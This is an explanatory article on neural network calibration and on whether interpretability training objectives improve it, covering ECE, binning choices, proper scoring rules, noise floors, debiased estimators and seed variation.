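# Calibration of neural network probabilities and whether interpretability objectives improve it

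## Predicted probabilities, calibration and interpretability objectives

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and ordinary mail. Neural network classifiers usually also give a probability for each class. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Interpretability is a separate aim, and concerns whether people can explain, inspect or correct what a network does. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) trained networks so that users could correct them more effectively, and found that calibration often improved too, although the training did not target it.

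### From logits to probabilities

For each input, a network computes raw scores called logits. A logit can be any number, and a higher one favours its class. With two classes a single logit z is enough, and the sigmoid function converts it into a probability for the positive class:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 and a logit of 2 gives about 0.88. With more than two classes there is one logit per class, and the softmax function does the conversion. It takes the exponential of every logit and divides each result by the total:

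pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …), with one term in the sum for each class

An image classifier might output logits of 2 for otter, 1 for beaver and 0 for bear. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier therefore predicts "otter" with a confidence of about 0.67, where confidence means the probability it gives to the class it predicts.

If every logit doubles, to 4, 2 and 0, the order of the classes stays the same but the confidence rises to 0.87. Two networks can therefore predict the same class for every input and still differ widely in confidence. Softmax guarantees only that the outputs are positive and add up to one. Checking whether predictions with a confidence of 0.67 are right 67% of the time requires comparing them with real outcomes.

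### What calibration asks

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) uses an example from the UK Met Office. Over many days with a forecast of an 80% chance of rain, it should rain on about 80% of them. A single dry day would not prove the forecast wrong.

For a classifier, the corresponding condition is

P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

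If a classifier is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). A classifier is overconfident if its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if its confidence is lower. Guo and colleagues found that the networks of the time were mostly overconfident. This is less generally true now. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) cites evidence that some newer architectures are among the best calibrated.

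The condition above applies only to the class the network predicts, which according to Lane is the most common way to define calibration. A stricter definition covers all the classes at once. If a flower classifier gives 70% to one species of iris, 10% to a second and 20% to a third, then flowers with that forecast should belong to those species in those proportions. With two classes, the two definitions are equivalent.

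Calibration is a property of groups of cases. Suppose a calibrated model gives a patient a 70% probability of disease. Torabian and Urner (2024) point out in *Calibration Through the Lens of Interpretability* that this figure refers to everyone to whom the model gives 70%. The rate of disease among patients with this patient's features may differ. For example, half of the group could have a true risk of 50% and the other half 90%, and the model would still be calibrated.

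Even so, calibrated probabilities are useful for making decisions. Silva Filho and colleagues give the standard rule, which is to treat a case as positive when its probability exceeds

cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

If missing a disease is nine times as harmful as ordering an unnecessary scan, the threshold for ordering a scan is a predicted risk of 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. This rule depends on predicted risks matching the actual rates of illness. If 15% of the patients with a predicted risk of 5% are ill, a doctor who follows the rule will send home people who should have been scanned.

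### Calibration and accuracy

A calibrated classifier can be useless. *On Individual Risk* (2014) describes two forecasters in a place where it rains on half of all days. One ignores the weather and forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day. The other has a crystal ball, forecasts either 0% or 100%, and is always right. Both are calibrated, but only the second helps anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Any classifier can similarly be calibrated by always outputting the base rate (the overall frequency of the event). If 10% of patients have a disease, a model that outputs 10% for every patient is calibrated but doesn't distinguish between patients.

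A model can also be accurate but badly calibrated, as Torabian and Urner show with a short construction. Suppose a model gives every sick patient a 51% probability of illness and every healthy patient 49%. With a cut-off at 50% it makes no mistakes, but it is badly calibrated because all of the patients at 51% are ill and none of those at 49% are.

The constant forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to tell cases apart. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, argue from examples like these that researchers should not use calibration measures to choose between systems. They would use them only to diagnose faults during development, and would compare systems on scores that reflect both calibration and discrimination, such as the Brier score. Their position is stricter than common practice, but it addresses a real risk for any claim about improved calibration.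 A training method could lower calibration error simply by pulling every prediction towards the base rate, which would make the probabilities less informative.

### Training, seeds and temperature scaling

Researchers normally divide their labelled examples into three sets. They train the network on the training set, use the validation set to choose settings and make adjustments, and hold back the test set until the final evaluation. For the image collection CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues used 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing.

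Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, to reduce a loss. For classifiers, the loss is usually cross-entropy, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. A network overfits when it fits peculiarities of its training examples that do not recur in new data. Many researchers suspect that overfitting is one cause of overconfidence.

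A regulariser is any addition to training that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. *h-calibration* (2025) lists several that researchers have tried as remedies for poor calibration, including weight decay, which keeps weights small; label smoothing, which replaces targets of 100% with slightly lower ones; mixup, which trains on blends of two examples; and early stopping, which ends training before the model fully fits the training data.

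Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further, often on a smaller dataset or with a different loss. It can change all of the weights or only those in some layers.

Training also involves chance, such as in the starting weights and the order of the examples. A seed is a number that fixes these random choices so that others can repeat a run exactly. Studies differ in which choices the seed controls, so the spread of results across seeds does not always reflect the same source of variation. *Calibration Meets Explanation* (Li, Hu and Chen, 2022) averages its results over five seeds. Laguna and colleagues use ten, which are ten simulations in their experiments on synthetic data but ten initialisations of the network in those on chest X-rays.

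It is also possible to repair a network's probabilities without retraining it. The best-known method is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single number T before the softmax:

p = softmax(z / T)

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence, and one below 1 raises it. In the otter example, T = 2 lowers the confidence from 0.67 to 0.51. A developer chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled examples the network did not train on, without changing the network's weights.

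Dividing the logits by a positive temperature T cannot change which one is largest, so accuracy is unaffected. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that no other linear transformation of the logits has this property. They also trace the method back to the statistician David Cox, who used an equivalent formula in 1958 to test whether binary forecasts were calibrated. Guo and colleagues, who brought it to neural networks, could fit T in a fraction of a second. The method applies the same T to every input, so it cannot correct both errors if a network is overconfident on one kind of image and underconfident on another.

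### Kinds of interpretability objective

An interpretability objective is a loss term that rewards a model for being easier to explain, inspect or correct. It usually sits beside the ordinary loss, in a form that Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) set out in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × explanation loss

The number λ sets how much weight the explanation gets.

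In this literature, a concept is a human-understandable attribute of an input, such as "has wings" or "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs). A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict concepts from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. An attribution is a score for how much one part of an input, such as a word or an image region, contributed to a prediction.

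The main kinds of objective are as follows:

- Concept-based objectives tie the prediction to concepts, most strictly in a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts the concepts and then predicts the label from those alone.
- Attribution-based objectives act on the attribution scores, as in the method of Li and colleagues, which penalises a language model when its attributions, multiplied by its confidence, are larger on an example it gets wrong than on one it gets right.
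- Supervision by human rationales rewards agreement with the parts of an input that people regard as justifying the label, either in the attributions or in the network's attention map (the weights with which it combines parts of the input); *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) describes the version for text.
- Gradient penalties discourage the output from reacting to small changes in features that an expert has marked as irrelevant, an approach that *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) credits to work by Ross and colleagues in 2017.
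- Sparsity objectives push most weights or attributions to zero so that there is less to inspect, and Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, enforce this as a hard constraint that leaves only about one weight in a thousand in their sparsest models.

These kinds overlap, since a gradient is a common form of attribution. They also differ in how closely they relate to calibration. Li and colleagues designed their penalty to improve calibration, and its formula includes confidence. An improvement from it is therefore weaker evidence that interpretability objectives improve calibration as a side effect than an improvement from a loss without a confidence term.

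A lower explanation loss also does not prove that a network makes its decisions differently. Dembinsky and colleagues tested this with pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds, to which they added misleading cues such as a coloured square that appeared with particular labels. They used outlines of the clothing as rationales. Objectives that acted on attributions improved a measure of how well the explanations matched the outlines by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Using the outlines to alter the training images instead, for example by removing everything except the clothing, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. A network's explanations can therefore look much better while its behaviour barely changes. If calibration improves after training with an explanation loss, it would be premature to attribute this to better reasons for the predictions.

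### The question

Laguna and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary networks for concept interventions, in which a user supplies correct concept values and the prediction changes accordingly. They write that this fine-tuning "often yields better-calibrated predictions". Before presenting their results, they say they expect it to strengthen the network's reliance on concepts and to "have a regularising effect".

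If reliance on concepts improves the probabilities, the improvement is due to interpretability. If the fine-tuning merely acts as a regulariser, weight decay or label smoothing might have the same effect without concepts. The fine-tuning also used labelled validation data that the original network was not trained on, and this new data alone might correct some overconfidence.

The first question is whether the improvement in calibration is real or small enough to come from random variation between training runs. If it is real, a comparison with fine-tuning on the same data without the interpretability term can show whether the improvement depends on that term. An improvement that does depend on it may still have little practical value if temperature scaling achieves as much.

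The answer matters to people who act on a classifier's probabilities. Laguna and colleagues consider a doctor who reads chest X-rays with a network's help and corrects its findings where they are wrong. If the network gives a 95% probability that an image shows nothing abnormal, the doctor may reasonably move on to the next patient. But if such predictions are right only 80% of the time, one in five of those patients has an abnormality that needed attention. Guo and colleagues describe an automated system that passes a case to a human doctor when its confidence is low. An overconfident network would pass on too few cases.

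Whether interpretability objectives improve calibration also matters to whoever builds the system. Concept labels can be expensive, particularly when radiologists have to supply them. A hospital might still want them so that its doctors can correct the model, but it would need to know whether training with them lets it skip a separate recalibration step.

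## How calibration is measured

To find out whether fine-tuning has improved a network's calibration, researchers have to measure it before and after. A test set shows whether each prediction was right, but not how likely it was to be right. Every measure of calibration therefore pools many predictions, and different ways of pooling them can give different results.

### The reliability curve

A reliability curve compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. Guo and colleagues describe the usual way to build one from a network's confidence:

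1. Run the network on a labelled test set, and record its confidence in each prediction and whether the prediction was correct.
2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, called bins, and sort the cases into them by confidence.
3. Work out the average confidence and the share of correct predictions in each bin.
4. Plot the share correct against the average confidence, with one point per bin.

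If the model is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from random variation. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence. Suppose that 1,000 test cases fall into three bins:

| Cases | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

All three points are below the diagonal, so this model is overconfident throughout. The curve alone doesn't show how many cases each point represents, and a large gap may come from only a few cases.

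### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the curve to one number. Naeini and colleagues introduced it in 2015, and Guo and colleagues made it their main measure two years later. It is the average gap over the bins, weighted by the number of cases in each:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share correct in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b and n is the total. In the example,

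ECE = 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.09

The model's confidence is therefore wrong by nine percentage points on average. Because the model is overconfident in all three bins, 0.09 is also the difference between its average confidence (0.835) and its accuracy (0.745). If a model is overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others, its ECE is larger than this difference.

ECE does not show whether the error comes from overconfidence or underconfidence. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) divides calibration error into overconfident and underconfident parts, which add up to the total. This division would be useful for judging a fine-tuning method, since a method that only lowers confidence will help an overconfident network and harm an underconfident one.

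Using 15 bins, Guo and colleagues found that most of their networks had an ECE between 4% and 10%. The values ranged from 0.4%, for a network that read house numbers, to 16.5%, for a 110-layer network on the 100-class image dataset CIFAR-100.

Several related measures have similar names, so values from two papers are comparable only if their definitions match. Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.10 in the example. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) mostly uses the square root of the average squared gap, which gives large gaps more weight and is 0.092 in the example. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) weights each bin by its width instead of its number of cases, but still calls the result ECE.

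### Top-class, class-wise and positive-class calibration

The ECE above is a top-class measure. It uses only the probability of the class the network predicts, so it can leave out other probabilities that matter. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a patient with a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of some other condition. The treatment may well depend on the 10% chance of aggressive cancer, which top-class ECE ignores.

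To measure class-wise calibration, researchers compare each class's predicted probability with how often that class occurs, then average the errors over all classes. Using class-wise instead of top-class error can change which method looks best. Kumar and colleagues cite work in which temperature scaling had the lower top-class error, but vector scaling, which gives each class's logit its own multiplier, had the lower class-wise error.

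Class-wise values also tend to be much smaller. The average over K classes cannot exceed 2/K, because the predicted probabilities and the class frequencies each add up to one. With 1,000 classes the maximum is 0.002, so a class-wise ECE of 0.001 would be very poor.

With two classes, researchers often measure positive-class calibration, which compares the predicted probability of the positive class, such as "ill", with how often it occurs. Suppose a model gives half of its patients a 10% risk of illness and the other half a 90% risk, but 20% of the first group and all of the second are ill. The model's confidence is 0.9 in every case, and it is right for 80% of the first group and 100% of the second, or 90% overall, so its top-class ECE is zero. But both risk estimates are wrong by ten percentage points, so its positive-class ECE is 0.10. Even with two classes, top-class calibration therefore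 does not guarantee full calibration, because errors in the two groups can offset each other.

*Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (Gruber and Buettner, 2022) describes a more extreme case. Replacing any classifier's confidence in every prediction with its overall accuracy reduces its top-class ECE to zero without changing its predictions. But because every prediction then has the same confidence, the confidence no longer helps anyone tell which predictions are more likely to be correct.

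The strictest definition of calibration covers all the class probabilities at once and is the hardest to check. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) explains that checking it requires estimating outcome frequencies for each combination of probabilities, and that few test cases share similar combinations when there are many classes.

### Equal-width and equal-mass bins

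Guo and colleagues used equal-width bins, which divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of the same length. Equal-mass bins each contain the same number of cases, so their widths vary.

The choice between equal-width and equal-mass bins matters because confidence is often very unevenly distributed. A network trained on CIFAR-10 gives most images a confidence close to 1. With 15 equal-width bins, most of the test set falls into the top bin, and some lower bins may have only one or two images. Equal-mass binning avoids sparse bins, but its lowest bin may cover a very wide range of confidence.

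In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) compared equal-width and equal-mass bins in simulations. They fitted curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers and used the curves to generate artificial test sets whose true calibration error they knew. Equal-mass bins gave estimates closer to the true error on average. They also cite a 2019 study by Nixon and colleagues, in which rankings of recalibration methods were more consistent with equal-mass bins.

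*Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) cites evidence that measures with adaptive bins, such as equal-mass bins, can still rank models differently depending on the settings.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives each prediction a penalty based on the actual outcome and averages the penalties, so it needs no bins. A rule is proper if a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty by stating the true probability, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher expected penalty.

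Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the penalty is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if not). A forecast of 70% has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while a forecast of 100% has an expected penalty of 0.30, so forecasters can lower their expected penalty by exaggerating.

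The Brier score squares the difference instead. If the event has probability q and the forecast is p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when p = q, so the Brier score is strictly proper. In the example, the expected penalty is 0.21 for the honest forecast of 70% and 0.30 for the exaggerated one.

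Log loss, the −log(p) penalty that cross-entropy averages, is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a model gives the correct class a probability of 1%, the log loss is 4.6 and the Brier penalty is 0.98. At 0.01%, the log loss doubles to 9.2, while the Brier penalty only rises to almost 1. A few extreme errors can therefore dominate the average log loss.

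ECE is not a proper scoring rule, since always stating the base rate brings it to zero.

### Conventions and reference values for the Brier score

The Brier score has two common versions. Kumar and colleagues use the binary one, which squares the error in the probability of the positive class. Gruber and Buettner sum the squared errors over all classes. With two classes, both errors are the same size, so the second version gives twice the first.

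A constant forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 in the binary version, since (0.5)² = 0.25 whatever the outcome, and 0.5 in the summed version. On balanced labels, this is the best score possible without any information about individual cases. With K classes, a uniform forecast gives each class 1/K, and its summed score is

(1 − 1/K)² + (K − 1) × (1/K)² = 1 − 1/K

The Brier score sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot label over all K classes. A uniform prediction scores 1 − 1/K, which is 0.9 for ten classes and 0.99 for a hundred. Some software divides the sum by K, which makes the values much smaller.

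For a binary problem with imbalanced classes, the natural baseline is the Brier score from always predicting the base rate. If 10% of patients are ill, that baseline is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so a model that scores 0.08 is only slightly better than one that ignores symptoms. The same score would be good on balanced labels, where the baseline is 0.25.

### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate the contributions of calibration and discrimination to the Brier score. Group the cases by the probability the model gave them. Let pₖ be the forecast in group k, oₖ the observed frequency of the event in that group, nₖ the number of cases in it, and ō the frequency in the whole test set. Then

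Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

where

- reliability = Σ (nₖ / n)(pₖ − oₖ)²
- resolution = Σ (nₖ / n)(oₖ − ō)²
- uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

Reliability is the average squared calibration gap, so despite the name, lower is better. Resolution measures how far the groups' observed frequencies are from the overall frequency, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the labels, so it is the same for every model tested on the same cases.

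Three hypothetical models predict balanced binary labels. The first always assigns each class a probability of 0.5. The other two correctly classify 90% of the cases in each class, but one always assigns its predicted class a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.90.

| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
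| 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.0081 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.0981 | 0.09 |
| 0.90 or 0.10 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 |

Although the second model's calibration is worse than the first's, its Brier score is much lower, entirely because of its better resolution. Fine-tuning may likewise lower a network's Brier score only by making the network better at telling cases apart, so a lower Brier score alone is not evidence of better calibration.

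The third model, however, is the second one recalibrated, with every 0.99 changed to 0.90 and every 0.01 to 0.10. The same cases still share a forecast, so resolution is unchanged and the whole fall of 0.0081 in the Brier score comes from better calibration. Gruber and Buettner prove that this holds for any recalibration that never maps two different forecasts to the same one, which includes temperature scaling. The change in the Brier score then measures the improvement without bins, and in their experiments it was stable even on small test sets. Fine-tuning changes which cases receive the same forecast, so this method cannot isolate its effect on calibration.

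Murphy's formula is exact only for groups of identical forecasts. A neural network can give almost every case a different probability, so researchers have to use bins or another kind of smoothing, and the three terms become estimates. Every proper score, including log loss, has a similar decomposition.

### Errors that bins can hide

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) identifies sampling noise in the averages and opposite gaps between confidence and accuracy that cancel within a bin as the two sources of error in binned ECE.

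Gaps in opposite directions can cancel when they fall in the same bin. Suppose a model gives 100 cases a confidence of 0.79 and gets 89 right, and gives another 100 a confidence of 0.81 and gets 71 right. If one bin ends at 0.80, the two groups fall in separate bins, each with a gap of 0.10, so the ECE is 0.10. Now suppose fine-tuning lowers the second group's confidence to 0.80 and changes nothing else. Under Guo and colleagues' convention, a confidence of exactly 0.80 belongs to the lower bin, so all 200 cases are now in the same bin. Their average confidence is 0.795 and 80% are correct, so the ECE drops to 0.005, even though the average gap of the two groups has only fallen from 0.10 to 0.095.

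Moving the bin edges can have the same effect without any change to the model. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues warn that the choice of bins "enables the analyst to fudge results", intentionally or not.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, cancellation within bins can make the binned error lower than the true error but never higher. For any set of bins and any model whose outputs vary continuously from 0 to 1, they also construct data on which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49.

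They also looked for this effect in a real image classifier. They recalibrated it on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and measured its error on 25,000 images with different numbers of bins. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with more bins. They conclude that earlier papers reported errors that were too low. However, part of the increase could be sampling noise, which also grows with the number of bins.

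### The noise floor

Sampling noise pushes ECE upwards. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, the share of correct predictions in a bin will rarely match the average confidence exactly. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so chance gaps in either direction add up instead of cancelling.

It is possible to estimate the size of this effect. Suppose a bin has n_b cases and each has a probability p of being correct. The share correct then varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n_b). If the variation is roughly normal, its average absolute size is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. Weighting each bin by n_b/n and adding up gives

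expected ECE ≈ √(2/π) × (1/n) × Σ √(n_b × p_b(1 − p_b))

where p_b is the confidence in bin b. This is the formula in *Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (2026), a paper on fitting simulation models, whose authors needed to know how much calibration error to expect by chance. If all B bins have the same number of cases, n/B, it becomes

expected ECE ≈ √(2/π) × √(B/n) × (mean of √(p(1 − p)) over the bins)

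With 15 bins and a confidence of about 0.8, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ECE of about 0.039 on 1,000 test cases and 0.012 on 10,000. Halving the expected ECE takes four times as many cases. The normal approximation behind these figures requires enough cases in each bin, and a common rule of thumb is at least five expected correct predictions and five expected errors per bin.

The same paper shows how much the number of bins affects ECE. With 1,000 test cases from a simulated queue, the observed ECE rose from 0.025 with 5 bins to 0.059 with 50. The floor rose by at least as much, from 0.019 to 0.056, so it was about three quarters of the observed ECE with 5 bins and about 95% of it with 50.

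It would be wrong to correct for this by simply subtracting the floor, because noise matters less when the true gap is large. Gruber and Buettner derive a formula for the average measured gap. For a bin of 67 cases with a confidence of 0.80, it gives roughly the following results:

| True share correct | True gap | Average measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

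If fine-tuning removed a true gap of 0.05 in this bin, the measured gap would fall by only about 0.02 on average. ECE can therefore make a real improvement look smaller, and it can also indicate miscalibration where there is none.

The floor also depends on the model's confidence. With 15 bins and 1,000 cases, it is about 0.039 if confidence is around 0.80 and about 0.021 if confidence is around 0.95. A method that makes a network less confident raises this floor, so comparing raw ECE values on a small test set slightly disadvantages that method.

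Detecting a small calibration error takes a lot of data. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 cases, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable. They add that the same bias is a problem for methods that train on a calibration error computed from small batches.

Using more bins reduces cancellation but increases noise. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins increases with the size of the test set. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that, for squared gaps, the bias from noise becomes negligible if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues show that if researchers narrow the bins as they collect data, so that the number of cases per bin stays limited, the ECE of a perfectly calibrated model never falls to zero.

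The average Brier score and log loss do not have this upward bias. They vary by chance between test sets but are correct on average.

### Debiased estimators

One way to reduce the bias is to estimate the noise and subtract it. For squared gaps there is a simple formula, which Kumar and colleagues took from meteorology. For each bin, it replaces the squared gap with

(average confidence − share correct)² − (share correct)(1 − share correct) / (n_b − 1)

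If a bin has 67 cases with a confidence of 0.80, and 75% of them are correct, the squared gap is 0.0025 and the correction is about 0.0028. Subtracting the correction gives a slightly negative result. A five-point gap in a bin this small is no larger than chance would usually produce.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of cases needed for a good estimate grows with the square root of the number of bins for this estimator, but in proportion to the number of bins for the uncorrected one. The proof covers models that output a limited number of values, each for a reasonable share of cases. ECE has no such simple correction because it uses absolute gaps, so they simulate the noise in each bin and subtract its average effect. They prove no guarantee for this version, but it gave more accurate estimates than ordinary ECE on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

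Debiasing works poorly when bins have very few cases, and the formula above divides by zero if a bin has only one case. For this reason, *h-calibration* applies the correction to equal-mass bins but not to equal-width ones. Debiasing also doesn't recover gaps in opposite directions that cancel out within a bin.

Roelofs and colleagues propose another solution, ECE_sweep, which chooses the number of equal-mass bins automatically. It starts with a few bins and adds more as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. Higher confidence should normally mean higher accuracy, so a dip is probably noise.

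In their simulations, ECE_sweep was more accurate than the debiased estimator for realistic, miscalibrated networks, but less accurate for perfectly calibrated ones. To check whether a better estimator leads to better decisions, they used ordinary ECE and ECE_sweep to choose among three recalibration methods for each of ten image classifiers. Ordinary ECE identified the best method in three cases and ECE_sweep in seven, judged against curves fitted to the same networks' outputs.

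### Kernel and smooth calibration error

Kernel methods replace bins with a moving average. To estimate accuracy at a confidence of 0.80, they average over nearby cases, giving the closest ones the most weight. Without bin edges, the estimate no longer jumps when a prediction changes slightly.

The researcher still has to choose the width of the average, known as the bandwidth, which involves the same trade-off as choosing the number of bins. In Roelofs and colleagues' simulations, one kernel estimator had the least bias of all the methods for perfectly calibrated models but by far the most for realistic networks. They suspect its rule for choosing the bandwidth did not suit the skewed confidences of real networks.

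Smooth ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced in 2023, chooses the bandwidth automatically and produces a reliability curve and a single number. According to Berta, Braun and colleagues, the number is consistent with the distance from calibration, which is how far the predictions would have to move to become calibrated. This distance differs slightly from the quantity ECE estimates, so smooth ECE and ECE can give different values.

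### Isotonic reliability curves

Dimitriadis and colleagues proposed another way to avoid choosing bins in 2021. Their method, CORP, uses isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down. Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023), in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*, explain the standard algorithm:

1. Sort the cases by predicted probability and treat each outcome (1 or 0) as its own block.
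2. If a block has a higher average than the next one, merge the two and use their combined average.
3. Repeat until the averages never fall.

For example, five cases in order of predicted probability might have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second outcome is higher than the third, so the algorithm merges them into a block with an average of 0.5. The result is 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The blocks act as bins, but the data determine their edges, so two researchers with the same predictions and outcomes get the same curve. CORP also uses this curve to divide a proper score into parts like those in Murphy's decomposition.

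To show how much of a curve's deviation could be chance, researchers can add a consistency band. They keep the model's predicted probabilities and draw artificial outcomes from them, as if the model were perfectly calibrated. They fit a new curve to these outcomes, repeat the process many times, and shade the region that contains, say, the middle 95% of the curves at each probability. Where the real curve leaves the band, there is evidence of miscalibration.

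Isotonic curves avoid the arbitrary choice of bins but can still overfit, because the same data determine both the blocks and the gaps. They also assume that higher predictions go with higher observed frequencies. Where this is false, the method averages away the reversal.

### Tests of calibration

A researcher can test whether the observed error is larger than chance would produce in a calibrated model. One way is to take the same artificial outcomes used for a consistency band, compute ECE for each set, and check whether the real ECE is higher than 95% of those values. This accounts for the noise floor, including its dependence on the number of bins and the distribution of confidence.

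Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues offer a test without bins. They sort the cases by confidence and keep a running total of outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) minus confidence, divided by the number of cases. The total stays close to zero if the model is calibrated and drifts downwards if it is overconfident. Their statistic is the running total's largest distance from zero.

For the three-bin example at the start of the section, the total reaches about −0.09 at the end. If the model were calibrated, the standard deviation of the final total would be

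√(200 × 0.24 + 300 × 0.16 + 500 × 0.0475) / 1,000 ≈ 0.011

and the largest distance from zero would average about 1.25 times this, or 0.014. The model's overconfidence is therefore far beyond what chance would produce.

The running total can also detect some of the errors that bins hide. In the example with confidences of 0.79 and 0.80, it rises to 0.05 after the first group and then falls back, while the binned gap is almost zero. It is less sensitive to errors that switch direction many times as confidence rises, because the total stays close to zero.

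A significance test for calibration can flag a trivial error when the test set is large and miss a serious one when it is small. A test on one network also does not account for variation between training runs.

### Measuring error by recalibration

The most recent of these estimators estimates how much a model's score would improve with the best possible recalibration. For a proper score, this improvement equals the calibration part of the decomposition. Berta, Braun and colleagues extend the idea to absolute gaps, so it can estimate the same quantity as ECE.

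V-ECE divides the test set into five parts. It fits a recalibration function on four, measures the improvement on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used once for measurement. Each function is evaluated only on cases it was not fitted to, so overfitting cannot inflate the measured improvement. An imperfect function will miss some of the calibration error, so the estimate is on average no higher than the true value. Ordinary ECE tends to be too high on small test sets, so the two can be useful together.

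Berta, Braun and colleagues tested 17 estimators on 176 binary classifiers. They fitted a separate model to each classifier's real outcomes and used it to generate new labels, so they could compare the estimates with a known calibration error. When that error was measured using absolute gaps, most of the estimators that were fitted and evaluated on the same cases overestimated it in 69% to 98% of trials, while versions of V-ECE did so in 13% to 34%.

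For absolute gaps in binary problems, however, V-ECE was not significantly more accurate than ordinary binning (ECE with 15 equal-mass bins). Estimators that use the same cases twice were also better at ranking eight models by their calibration error on the same dataset. An estimator can overestimate every model's error and still rank the models correctly. With more than two classes, V-ECE was the most accurate estimator and the best at ranking models.

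## Reading calibration differences across random seeds

The measures in the previous section describe one trained network. Training it again with a different seed usually changes the calibration error, sometimes by a lot. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, fine-tuned four language models with CALM, which reduces overconfidence by rewarding less concentrated predictions. In the single run behind their main results, Mistral-7B had an ECE of 8.2%. When they repeated the training with three seeds, its average ECE was 14.9%. A difference in calibration error between two training methods is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much runs of the same method differ.

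### What a seed changes

Runs with different seeds can differ in one or more of these ways:

| What changes between runs | What the spread of results reflects |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | Where training starts |
| Order of the training examples | The path that training takes |
| Train-test split | Which cases the network learns from and which ones test it |
| Simulated dataset | Chance in generating the data |
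| Fit of the recalibrator | Only the last step, since the network stays the same |

A small spread across seeds may only mean that the runs shared almost everything. In *Inference-Time Decision Calibration for Temporal Classification*, Chagas, Buzelin and colleagues (2026) train a classifier on time series such as heart recordings, freeze it, and fit a recalibrator to its outputs on validation data. Repeating only the recalibration would not show how the results depend on the classifier. With temperature scaling and a fixed validation set, the best temperature would be the same in every run, so there would be no spread.

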